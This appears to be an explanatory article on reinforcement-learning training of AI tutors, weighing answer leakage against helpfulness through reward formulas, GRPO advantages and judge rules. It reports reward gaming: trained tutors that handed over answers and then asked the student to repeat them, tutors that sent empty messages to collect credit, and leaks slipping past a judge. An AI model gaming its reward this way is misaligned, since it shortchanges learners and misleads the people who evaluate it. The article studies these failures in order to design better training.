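# Answer leakage and helpfulness as conflicting rewards in training AI tutors

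## Two ways a tutor trained by reward can fail

An AI tutor is a language model that talks with a student to help them get better at a subject. Developers usually adapt a general-purpose assistant, either with written instructions or with further training, such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model holds many practice dialogues, a program gives each dialogue a numerical score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A second language model plays the student, because practice with real pupils would be slow and expensive. Researchers who trained tutors this way in 2025 and 2026 ran into a conflict between two rewards. Rewarding the student's success encourages the tutor to reveal the answer, but penalising the tutor for revealing it can produce one that gives no useful help.

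Suppose a student solving 3(x − 2) = 15 expands the bracket as 3x − 2 = 15, gets x = 17/3 and asks whether that is right. One tutor replies that it is wrong and that x = 7. Another replies, "You multiplied the x by 3. What else in the bracket does the 3 multiply?" A third asks, "What do you think you should do next?"

If the tutor states that x = 7, the exercise ends, and the student may well keep the same wrong idea about brackets. The question about the bracket directs the student to the faulty line but leaves them to work out that the 2 should have become a 6. Asking "What do you think you should do next?" doesn't reveal the answer, but it doesn't help the student either, because they have just done what they thought they should do next.

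Answer leakage is when the tutor gives the student the solution, or so much of it that only trivial work remains. Some papers call this "solution handover". Stating x = 7 is leakage, and so is asking "What is 21 divided by 3?", even though it is a question and never mentions 7. The empty question is an example of withholding, which is when the tutor discloses little and also fails to move the student forward. The tutor that pointed at the bracket also kept the answer back, but this wasn't withholding because the hint moved the student forward.

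Prompts alone can push a model from leaking answers towards withholding help. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) took 150 moments from real chemistry sessions when a student was stuck and had GPT 5.6 reply to each. When told only to respond as a tutor, the model gave a direct answer in 50.7% of replies. When also told to guide the student and not give the answer, it stopped giving direct answers, but it also stopped giving partial answers and hints, which had appeared in 43.3% of replies under the first prompt. Every reply under the second prompt asked a follow-up question. One student believed that the average atomic mass of a mixture of two isotopes was greater than the mass of either. Under the first prompt, the tutor wrote out the equation and the rest of the procedure. Under the second, it asked how the student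 would express the two fractions. Neither reply mentioned that an average has to lie between the two masses, which was what the student had misunderstood. The study looked only at single replies, so it shows how the model tends to respond under each prompt but not how the students would have fared.

### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied computer tutors, named the underlying problem of when to give students information and when to withhold it the "assistance dilemma". LearnLab's reference entry *Assistance dilemma* lists the benefits and risks of each choice. Giving more information supplies things the student would never have produced alone, but risks lower engagement and weaker memories. Giving less makes students construct the knowledge themselves, but may leave them floundering, frustrated and wasting time. According to the entry, the best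 level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows relative to that goal.

In the bracket problem, a student who knows the rule but slipped needs only a nudge towards the line with the mistake. A student who has never met the rule cannot work it out from a question, however well phrased, and probably needs a worked example. Older experiments with human tutors fit this. VanLehn et al. (2007) recount a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give a child just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

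The right amount of help also seems to change within one conversation. Ahtisham and colleagues also analysed 1,260 sessions in which chemistry students used a tutor with a detailed teaching protocol. When students first got stuck, their next turn was fully correct 39.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% by the sixth stuck turn or later. After one of the tutor's scripted questions had failed, students recovered in 28.1% of cases when the tutor asked another scripted question and in 39.8% when it addressed their error. The replies weren't randomly assigned, the 39.8% figure is based on only 88 cases, and a correct next turn doesn't establish lasting knowledge. Still, the pattern is evidence against always asking questions.

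Help that adapts in the way these results support is usually called scaffolding. The tutor uses questions, hints and feedback to let a student do a step they could not yet do alone. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes three properties from the education literature that distinguish scaffolding from help in general. Contingency means adjusting support to what the learner has shown, fading means reducing it over time, and transfer of responsibility means the learner gradually takes over the work. The working rule is to raise support after a failure and lower it after a success. If the question about the bracket doesn't help, the tutor might expand 2(y − 4) in full and ask the student to apply the idea to the original equation. If the student succeeds, the tutor might say nothing on the next equation with a bracket.

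Hou and colleagues also object to treating help as a single quantity. They distinguish how much of the work the tutor does from how much the student must decide before help arrives. A tutor could do all the arithmetic in the bracket problem and still leave the student to decide what the 3 multiplies. If they are right, a count of disclosed steps is a poor measure of how much thinking the tutor has taken over. Such a count also ignores timing. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage as *unauthorized* disclosure, which allows for times when the tutor should tell the student.

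*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why general assistants start out inclined to answer. Much of the text they first train on is questions followed by answers, and later training on human preferences rewards each reply for its immediate helpfulness, which puts questions that help only several turns later at a disadvantage.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is an attempt to change that inclination by changing what the model is rewarded for. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) built a training loop that later work draws on. Their tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The simulated student is another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stays fixed while training changes the tutor policy, meaning the tutor model treated as a rule for choosing the next message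 given the conversation so far.

Each round begins with a maths problem that the student model, working alone, solves in between 1% and 60% of attempts, so the problem is solvable but leaves room for improvement. The student and tutor models then talk for at most 16 turns. The student opens with an attempted solution in half the rounds, and the tutor opens in the other half. After the dialogue, the student model answers the same problem eight times with the conversation still in view, and the share of correct answers becomes the success part of the reward. The reported solve-rate gain is the student's solve rate after the dialogue minus its rate before.

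Next, a judge model reads the whole dialogue using two sets of instructions, one about leaked answers and one about the tutor's manner, and gives two verdicts on each. A single rejection fails the dialogue. A program then combines success and verdict into one number, with a fixed deduction for a rejected dialogue and small bonuses and penalties for format and length. Because the tutor gets no score for individual messages, training pushes every tutor message in a dialogue the same way, even if one is an excellent hint and another needlessly gives away the answer.

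For each problem, the loop produces eight complete practice dialogues, called rollouts. The update makes the tutor's messages from the better rollouts more likely and those from the worse ones less likely. The revised tutor then generates the next batch of dialogues. A full run took about 300 updates and two days on four graphics processors, and cost roughly $400.

"Better" and "worse" here are relative to the other rollouts on the same problem. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve maths problems. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $r$ the list of rewards in its group, the advantage of that rollout is

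$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes a rollout's messages more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the update is. The table shows four invented rollouts on the bracket problem, first with student success as the only reward, then with 1 deducted for the dialogue that leaks the answer.

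| Tutor's behaviour | Student's correct answers | Reward: success only | Advantage | Reward: leakage costs 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States x = 7 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | +1.34 | 0.00 | −1.34 |
| Points at the bracket | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.45 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| Gives a vague hint | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Asks an empty question | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −1.34 | 0.25 | −0.45 |

With success only, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so stating the answer gets the strongest push upwards. With the deduction, stating the answer is pushed down and the good hint gets the strongest push upwards. The empty question's advantage, in the last row, also rises from −1.34 to −0.45, though the question itself hasn't changed. If the second tutor had also stated the answer and lost its point, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0.50 and 0.25, and the empty question would have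 an advantage of +0.30. Training would then make empty questions more common, only because the other responses scored lower. Once leaks become rare, empty questions are compared with good hints again, provided the tutor still produces any.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages larger when nearly all attempts at a question succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is then small. If the four students above had scored 4, 4, 4 and 5 out of 8, the last dialogue would get an advantage of +1.73, more than the outright answer got in the table. If the student model samples its answers at random, that one extra point could be luck.

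Both failures have occurred in training. Macina and colleagues, who trained a later family of tutors called EDUARDO with a more stable algorithm related to GRPO, noticed two shortcuts during development. In one, the tutor told the student the answer and then asked the student to repeat it. In the other, the tutor sent messages with no content and was rewarded for progress the student would have made unaided.

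### Three meanings of "helpful"

Much of the confusion about whether such a tutor is "helpful" comes from using the word in different senses. In the training of general assistants, it mostly means pleasing the user in the moment. A student who asks for the answer and gets it will probably be pleased, but that is weak evidence of learning. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in effortful, active classes thought they were learning less but actually learned more. A tutor trained on students' own ratings could therefore improve its score by making the work easier.

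"Helpful" can also mean having the manner of a good teacher. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use this sense in the judge instructions they label "Helpfulness", under which the judge must reject a tutor that writes overlong messages, dominates the conversation, mixes languages, sounds unnatural or breaks off mid-sentence. The question "What do you think you should do next?" meets all of these reasonable requirements. Tests that look for a particular teaching behaviour have a related weakness. According to *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, they often check that a tutor avoids giving answers, or offers support, without checking whether that suited the moment. Ai2, the research institute that released their benchmark, describes good tutoring as a judgment about what a particular student needs at that moment, on that problem.

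The remaining sense is leaving the student more able than before, which is what the assistance dilemma is about. It is also the hardest to measure. Solve-rate gain is an attempt to measure it, but if the tutor has written "x = 7" in a conversation that the student can still see, the student may have copied all eight correct answers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and write that measuring real learning would need a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what they learned.

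### Teaching or measurement

There are two explanations for the conflict between success and disclosure. One is that the conflict is inherent in teaching. Some students cannot continue without information, but information from the tutor replaces work they might have done, so a designer would have to trade success off against disclosure under any reward. The assistance dilemma predates language models by years, which supports this view.

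The other explanation is that the conflict comes from how the student is tested. Giving away the answer earns the tutor reward because the test cannot distinguish a student who solved 3(x − 2) = 15 from one who copied the 7. If the student instead had to solve 4(x − 3) = 20 without seeing the tutor's messages, giving away the answer should no longer earn extra reward. Macina and colleagues argue for a version of this explanation, but they keep an explicit condition against handing over solutions, reasoning that training does not remove a behaviour merely because it is no longer rewarded.

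If the conflict between leakage and helpfulness comes from how tutors are measured, a better test should let a tutor leak less with little or no loss in what students can do afterwards. If the conflict is inherent in teaching, some of that loss should remain under any test, and it should fall on the students who most need to be told something. Simulated students can provide only part of the evidence, so trials with people are also needed.

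## One penalty weight between student success and disclosure

A simple way to train a tutor on two goals is to score each goal separately and add the scores with a weight. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, did this for single tutor messages. At each point in a set of maths dialogues they collected several possible replies, some from human tutors and some from language models of different sizes, and gave each reply the score

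$$s = \lambda y + (1 - \lambda) r$$

Here $y$ is a trained model's predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct, and $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of the reply's teaching quality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer the better of two replies whenever their scores differed by more than 0.1. DPO learns from stored pairs of better and worse replies, so the tutor holds no practice dialogues during training.

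The two goals hardly seemed to conflict when weighted equally. The predicted chance that a student's next answer would be correct was 0.65 with the trained tutor and 0.49 with GPT-4o, while their teaching ratings were 9.37 and 9.40 out of 10. Raising λ from 0.75 to 1 did not increase predicted success, and reducing it from 0.25 to 0 lowered the teaching rating, even though the rating was then the only goal.

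However, the improvement came mainly from asking easier questions. In one dialogue, a student had to find the profit on strawberries bought at \$50 a dozen and sold at \$30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen itself and asked for the total, a question with a predicted success of 0.59. The trained tutor asked for \$50 divided by 2, which had a predicted success of 0.84. A student could answer many such questions correctly and still be unable to solve the problem. The predictions are also uncertain. When two volunteers ranked replies by how likely a correct answer was, their rankings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06) or with the model's (0.08).

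Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measure success during training only on the original problem, after the dialogue ends, so they don't reward easy intermediate questions for their own sake.

### The reward formula

Their success term, $r_{sol}$, is the share of the student's final answers that are correct, and the teaching term, $r_{ped}$, is 1 if the judge accepts the dialogue and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

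$$r = r_{sol} + (r_{ped} - 1)\lambda$$

The second part is zero for an accepted dialogue, so the reward is the success rate. For a rejected dialogue, the reward is the success rate minus λ. If the student gets six of eight answers right, an accepted dialogue earns 0.75 whatever the value of λ, while a rejected one earns 0.25 when λ is 0.5 and −0.75 when λ is 1.5. λ is therefore a penalty weight here, and raising it makes student success matter relatively less, which is the opposite of its effect in the formula of Scarlatos and colleagues.

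The formula uses the success rate after the dialogue and ignores the rate before it. This doesn't affect training because all eight rollouts in a group concern the same problem and start from the same rate. Subtracting that rate from every reward would leave the differences between rewards unchanged.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" variant, in which a rejected dialogue earns −λ regardless of what the student can do afterwards:

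$$r_{hard} = \begin{cases} r_{sol} & \text{if the judge accepts} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the judge rejects} \end{cases}$$

In both versions, λ is only partly a penalty for disclosure. A tutor that writes messages the judge finds too long loses as much reward as one that gives away the answer. Because the penalty is deducted only once, a tutor whose dialogue will fail on length anyway loses nothing more by also giving away the answer.

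Some smaller terms concern format. The tutor gains 0.1 for ending the dialogue before the turn limit and loses 0.5 if a message runs past the length limit. It can gain up to 0.5 for putting its planning, which the student doesn't see, inside the correct tags, and loses 0.5 for each malformed tag.

### What happened as the penalty rose

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a separate tutor for each of six penalty weights and tested all six on 500 problems not used in training. In every run, the tutor had written instructions never to reveal the answer. A Qwen model had judged the dialogues in training, so the researchers used a judge from a different model family, Gemma3-27B, for the test in case the tutors had only learned to satisfy the Qwen judge.

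The table gives the main results, with some untrained models for comparison. The teaching score in the last column comes from a separate model that rates tutor messages, and higher is better. This score was not part of the reward.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leakage (% of dialogues) | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 11.3 | 29.3 | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 | −2.8 |
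| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Hard variant, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Hard variant without the success term | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6 | −1.5 |

With no penalty, training tripled leakage from 29.3% to 89.5%, despite the written instruction. The student model solves about 25% of these problems alone, so a gain of 36.2 points takes it to roughly 60%. The tutor model solved 66% of them before training. The student's result is therefore close to what it would get by copying the tutor's answers, including the wrong ones.

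With a penalty of 0.5, the tutor leaked in 25.1% of dialogues, 64 points fewer than without the penalty, and the student's gain fell by only 5.3 points. This tutor also leaked slightly less than the model before training and raised the student's solve rate by nearly three times as much. Student success and non-disclosure didn't conflict at that stage because the original model was not good at either.

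The conflict appears among the better tutors. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe their runs as tracing a Pareto frontier, the set of results where one objective cannot improve without the other getting worse. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowered student success by less than a tenth of a point for each point of leakage removed. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 cut leakage by another 19.7 points and student success by 9.7 points, or about half a point of success for each point of leakage.

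Not every run is on the frontier. The tutor trained with λ = 1.0 did worse on both measures than either the tutor trained with λ = 0.75 or the one trained with λ = 1.25. The tutor trained with no penalty is also off the frontier if the untrained models are included, because DeepSeek V3 gave the student a larger gain with about half the leakage.

The dip at λ = 1.0 makes it hard to treat λ as a predictable control. With 500 test dialogues, chance in the choice of problems typically shifts a leakage rate near 15% by about 1.6 points. That could explain the difference between 18.4% and 15.1%, but hardly the one between 18.4% and 10.6%. The larger difference more likely reflects variation between training runs, which would differ even at the same λ because each depends on randomly sampled dialogues. The published results give one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. The broad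 pattern from 0 to 1.5 is probably real, but a developer couldn't rely on the table to choose between 0.75 and 1.25.

Because the student can copy from the dialogue in the final test, it is also unclear how much the student loses as λ rises. The 15-point difference between λ = 0 and λ = 1.5 could include real help that the stricter tutor no longer gave, or it could consist largely of answers that the student could only repeat.

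### Low leakage with little help

The clearest sign that the tutor was withholding help comes from the run without the success term, a version of the hard variant in which the reward depended almost entirely on the judge's verdict. Leakage fell to 3.4%, but the student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the original model, so penalising disclosure did not by itself teach the tutor to help. The student's gain was 5 points smaller than in the ordinary hard run, while leakage was only 1.9 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

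LearnLM 2.0, Google's model for tutoring, goes further in the same direction. It leaked in only 0.9% of dialogues and had the best teaching score, but the student gained just 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may penalise leaking too heavily, which would limit its usefulness when a student needs more direct guidance. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the tutors in the sweep had trained for hundreds of rounds with this particular student model, whereas LearnLM had not encountered it before the test. Questions that work for a teenager may also do little for an 8-billion-parameter language model. Still, the tutor with the best teaching score barely improved the student's performance, so a high teaching score is weak evidence that the student can now do the problem.

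How the tutor learns from the reward also matters. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues generated a fixed set of dialogues and trained one model to imitate those that the judges accepted and another, with a multi-turn form of DPO, to prefer dialogues with higher rewards. The first model leaked answers in 36.0% of test dialogues, and its students gained 8.9 points. The second leaked in 35.6%, and its students gained 16.4 points. Both leaked more than the model they started from. A tutor trained only on stored dialogues gets no feedback on the new behavior it learns, which may be why the same kind of reward worked so much better when the tutor learned from live dialogues.

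### How far the frontier can move

A frontier drawn from a few training runs shows only what those runs achieved, so another tutor might be able to teach the same material while disclosing less.

*UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single reward at the end of the dialogue with a reward for each tutor message. It started from the same 7B tutor model and used the same test problems, student and judge. One part of the reward measures whether a message makes the student more likely to reply correctly. The other part sorts help into five levels, from open questions to worked examples. For each turn, a stronger model writes a hint at every level, and a program finds the level at which the student is most likely to reply correctly. The target is the level with one step less help. A message at the target level earns a bonus, and any other message gets a penalty that grows with its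 distance from the target.

In the bracket problem, suppose the student would do best when told to multiply the 2 by 3 as well. The target would then be a hint about the concept, such as a reminder that a number outside a bracket multiplies everything inside it. An empty question would lower the tutor's reward because it is two levels below the target. By contrast, λ directly penalises only too much help and leaves the success term to discourage too little.

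The resulting tutor produced a gain of 30.2 points with 12.9% leakage, better on both measures than the λ = 1.25 run. When Wei and colleagues removed the part of the reward based on levels of help, the gain fell to 23.5 points and leakage rose to 20.2%. The improvement over λ = 1.25 is small. They report that leakage fell by 14.6 percentage points, but 14.6% is the relative reduction. The actual difference is 2.2 points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 500 dialogues. Their training also used hints and model answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, which may account for some of the improvement.

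A more capable tutor may matter more than a better reward. In *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026) applied Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' formula, with λ = 0.75, to an 8B model that reasons before it replies. The student gained 28.1 points, and GPT-4o-mini, which had also been the judge in training, measured a leakage rate of 18.0%. Adding a reward for good teaching plans in the tutor's private reasoning, along with a prompt based on a well-known method for solving maths problems, changed these figures only slightly, to 29.4 points and 17.2%.

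The tests also included larger models that had no such training. GPT-5.2 raised the student's solve rate by 29 points with ordinary tutoring instructions and by 34 points with the problem-solving prompt, and the judge found no leaked answers in either case. Those gains are close to what the 7B tutor achieved by giving away nearly every answer. If the measurement is right, much of the trade-off in the original sweep reflects the limited skill of a small tutor. Size alone doesn't guarantee good results, since Gemini 3 Pro raised the solve rate by only 1 and 8 points, with about 40% leakage.

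Leakage rates from different studies are not really comparable, which weakens that conclusion. Lee and colleagues used a different judge from the original test and counted leaking responses rather than leaking dialogues. When Macina and colleagues tested the original Qwen2.5-7B with another judge and a somewhat different dialogue set-up, they found leakage in 93% of dialogues, compared with 29.3% in the original test. One of the tutors trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues leaked in 83%.

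### When telling earns more than guiding

The formula itself explains some of these results. The rest of this section analyzes what the formula implies, using invented success rates rather than further experimental findings.

Suppose the judge rejects every dialogue in which the tutor tells the student the answer and accepts every dialogue in which the tutor guides. Let $s_{tell}$ and $s_{guide}$ be the student's success rates afterwards. Telling earns $s_{tell} - \lambda$ and guiding earns $s_{guide}$, so telling earns more when

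$$s_{tell} - s_{guide} > \lambda$$

Telling the student the answer earns more reward than guiding them when it raises their chance of success by more than the penalty. That increase varies by problem. Suppose students who are told the answer succeed 90% of the time on both an easier and a harder problem. With guidance, they succeed 50% of the time on the easier problem but only 10% on the harder one.

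| Dialogue | Student success | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 0.75 | Reward, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor tells the answer | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| Tutor guides, easier problem | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tutor guides, harder problem | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0.5, guiding earns more reward than telling on the easier problem (0.50 versus 0.40), but less on the harder one (0.10 versus 0.40). A single penalty weight can therefore train a tutor to guide students through problems they could nearly do and give away the answers to those they find difficult. An average leakage rate would hide this, because a tutor that leaks in a quarter of dialogues might leak occasionally at every level of difficulty or on nearly all of the hardest quarter.

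This is arguably how a tutor should behave, since a student who is far from a solution often needs to be told something. But the tutor gets the same reward for success whether the student copies "7" or follows a worked example and could now do the next problem. The penalty is also the same if the judge treats both as disclosure.

The tutor's own ability also matters. If it usually gets a problem wrong, telling the student its answer won't help, and $s_{tell}$ will be low. Telling increases the reward most on problems that the tutor can solve but cannot teach this student to solve. As a tutor gets better at maths, the number of these problems grows unless its teaching improves too. The same λ can therefore lead to different behaviour in two models. This may partly explain why Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found such different leakage rates at λ = 0.75, though their judges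 also differed.

Breaking down leakage by problem difficulty would test this account. If it is correct, the dialogues in which the tutor leaks the answer at λ = 0.5 should mostly involve problems where guidance rarely works and the tutor's own answers are usually right.

### Penalties above 1

Success ranges from 0 to 1, so an accepted dialogue earns at least 0 and a rejected one earns at most 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, every accepted dialogue earns more than every rejected one. At λ = 1.25, a tutor that gives away the answer earns −0.25 when the student gets eight out of eight answers right, while a tutor that says nothing useful earns 0 when the student gets none right.

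The formatting terms can occasionally reverse this order, because correct use of the planning tags is worth up to 0.5 and the margin at λ = 1.25 is only 0.25. But there is no obvious reason why leaking tutors should format their planning better. The bonus for ending early might well favour them, since giving the answer is quick, but at 0.1 it is smaller than the margin.

So telling the student the answer should never be the better choice when λ is above 1, but the tutors trained at 1.25 and 1.5 still leaked answers in 15.1% and 5.4% of test dialogues. Something other than the trade-off between success and the penalty must explain these leaks.

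An obvious candidate is a judge that misses some leaks. If the training judge misses a fraction $m$ of them, telling earns on average $s_{tell} - (1 - m)\lambda$. On the harder problem above, with λ = 1.25, telling again earns the higher reward once the judge misses more than 36% of leaks. A high miss rate on one kind of leak could be enough. If the tutor found a way of giving away answers that the judge usually misses, training would make it more common, because an undetected leak earns the full 0.9. The Gemma judge might then detect leaks in the test that the Qwen judge had missed in training.

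Wrongly rejecting good dialogues weakens the penalty too. If each of the judge's four verdicts on a dialogue had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a good one, about 19% of good dialogues would incur the penalty λ. Guiding would then sometimes be penalized as telling is, and the average difference in penalty between them at λ = 1.25 would shrink to about 1.02.

The tutors may also just not have finished learning. Each run used only about a fifth of the training problems.

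Raising the penalty above λ = 1.25 can still do further harm, even though every accepted dialogue already earns more than every rejected one at that value, because group-relative training uses the distance of each reward from the group's average. Here are the four invented rollouts on 3(x − 2) = 15 from the previous section, with their advantages at increasing values of λ. The judge rejects only the tutor that states the answer.

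| Tutor's behaviour | Student's correct answers | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States x = 7 | 8 of 8 | −1.34 | −1.52 | −1.60 | −1.71 |
| Points at the bracket | 6 of 8 | +1.34 | +1.18 | +1.07 | +0.80 |
| Gives a vague hint | 4 of 8 | +0.45 | +0.51 | +0.53 | +0.57 |
| Asks an empty question | 2 of 8 | −0.45 | −0.17 | 0.00 | +0.34 |

The order of the four rewards is the same in every column. But as λ rises, the leaked dialogue lowers the average until the empty question is no longer below it. At λ = 1.5 training stops discouraging the empty question, and at λ = 3 it encourages it. The good hint's lead over the empty question also shrinks, from 1.79 to 0.46. With a very large penalty, only whether the judge accepted the dialogue would matter in such a group.

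In this way, a disclosure penalty can produce withholding even though withholding never earns more reward than a good hint. This could have contributed to the lower student success at λ = 1.5, but one run per setting is too few to tell.

### When the judge rejects every rollout

The penalty has no effect at all if the judge rejects all eight rollouts on a problem. Each then earns its success rate minus λ, and the average reward is the average success rate minus λ. When the program subtracts one from the other, λ cancels:

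$$A_i = \frac{(s_i - \lambda) - (\bar{s} - \lambda)}{\text{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\text{std}(s)}$$

Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change their standard deviation either, so the update is the same as it would be with no penalty, whether λ is 1.5 or 100. It favours the rejected dialogue after which the student was most successful, which is often the one where the tutor gave the answer most plainly.

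Suppose all the tutors in a group leak. One states the full solution, and its student scores eight out of eight. Another reveals most of the steps but leaves the last one to its student, who scores four out of eight. The second tutor is closer to acceptable teaching, but training pushes the tutor towards the first one's behaviour.

How often all eight rollouts in a group are rejected depends on the judge. If each rollout has an independent 70% chance of rejection, all eight are rejected about 6% of the time. At 90%, this rises to 43%. At 93%, the leakage rate that Macina and colleagues found for the untrained model, it would be 56%. These numbers are only illustrations, since real rejections would cluster on particular problems. Still, at the start of training, a stricter judge could produce many groups in which the penalty has no effect and telling the student the answer is reinforced most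 strongly.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Even slight differences in success among rejected dialogues then count about as much as the difference between accepted and rejected dialogues in a mixed group. Thinking Machines, an AI company, leaves the division out of its version of the method because of this kind of distortion. Without the division, λ would still cancel in a fully rejected group, but the push towards telling would usually be weaker than the push away from it in mixed groups.

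Under the hard variant, if the judge rejects all eight dialogues, each earns −λ, so every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as Wei and colleagues do, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Formatting terms aside, the group produces no update. The tutor isn't pushed towards giving away the answer, but it also learns nothing from the problem, even if one dialogue was nearly acceptable. The variant also removes the incentive to give away answers on harder problems, since a rejected dialogue gets no credit for the student's success whenever λ is above zero.

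In practice, the hard variant didn't produce a better tutor. It had almost the same leakage as the ordinary run with λ = 1.5 (5.3% and 5.4%), but its student gained only 12.6 points, compared with 21.2. A plausible reason is that rejecting dialogues loses information. However, when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues let the tutors plan privately before each message, the hard variant's gain rose to 20.5 points while the λ = 1.5 tutor's fell to 17.0, and the hard variant leaked slightly less (6.9% compared with 7.4%).

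## What counts as giving the answer away

The tutor receives the leakage penalty only when the judge rejects a dialogue, so the judge's instructions determine what the tutor learns to avoid. Dinucu-Jianu et al. (2025) and Macina et al. (2026) gave their judges different rules, particularly for help that stops short of stating the answer.

### The 2025 and 2026 rules

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues asked their judge whether the tutor had guided the student properly or had revealed "too much information too early". The judge should reject a tutor that gives the full answer upfront, reveals all the key steps in one message without involving the student, or walks through the entire solution without engaging them meaningfully. It should accept a tutor that confirms correct reasoning, corrects mistakes, or explains a part in more detail when the student doesn't understand it.

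The instructions include sample verdicts. In an accepted dialogue, a student asks how to integrate $xe^{2x}$ and the tutor asks which technique suits a product of functions. The student suggests integration by parts, and the tutor asks how they would split the product. In a rejected dialogue, a student asks how to find a limit and the tutor replies that it is 5. Most real tutoring falls between these two. Words such as "upfront", "all" and "entire" also describe extreme behaviour. A tutor can avoid it by giving one step at a time and waiting for a reply after each.

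The 2026 rule by Macina and colleagues is stricter. The judge must reject a dialogue if the tutor does any of these things:

- states the final answer, in any form, before the student has written it
- names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything
- lays out the complete solution path, so that the student has only arithmetic or restating left to do

The same rules apply to hints phrased as questions, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x. The tutor may name a method once the student has made an attempt. At any point, even before an attempt, it may ask guiding questions, narrow down the options or demonstrate an idea on a different example. The judge must quote the offending message to reject a dialogue.

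The table applies both rules to the equation 3(x − 2) = 15. The messages are invented, and the verdicts follow from the wording of the rules, so a judge model might decide differently.

| Situation | Tutor's message | 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student has just read the problem | "x = 7." | Reject | Reject |
| The student asks how to start | "Expand the bracket." | Accept | Reject |
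| The student asks how to start | "What do you get when you expand the bracket?" | Accept | Reject |
| The student has written 3x − 2 = 15 | "The 3 multiplies the 2 as well." | Accept | Accept |
| The tutor has already supplied 3x = 21 | "What is 21 divided by 3?" | Depends on how involved the student was | Reject |

The rules differ most when a student hasn't started. The 2026 rule leaves the choice of method to the student, which is close to Hou and colleagues' distinction between doing a student's work and making a student's decisions.

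That protection could harm a student who has no idea what to do. Macina and colleagues tell the tutor to count a proposed method, a written step, a guess or a description of a dead end as an attempt, but not "how do I do this?" If a student has tried and still can't produce an attempt, the tutor may demonstrate the key idea on another example, such as 2(y − 4), and ask the student to apply it. Guidelines for human teachers have been more relaxed. *MathDial* (2023), a collection of dialogues between real teachers and simulated students, allowed teachers to give a partial or full answer, mostly when a student was stuck. The form they filled in afterwards had an option for students who succeeded only after the teacher revealed the answer.

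### Funnelling and focusing

Macina and colleagues based their treatment of questions on research in maths classrooms. In 1994, the education researcher Terry Wood described two ways teachers use questions, which Dooley (2009) summarises in *Primary pupils in whole-class mathematical conversation*. A teacher who funnels asks a series of leading questions to steer students towards a procedure the teacher has already chosen. A teacher who focuses draws students' attention to the critical aspects of the problem and leaves them responsible for resolving it.

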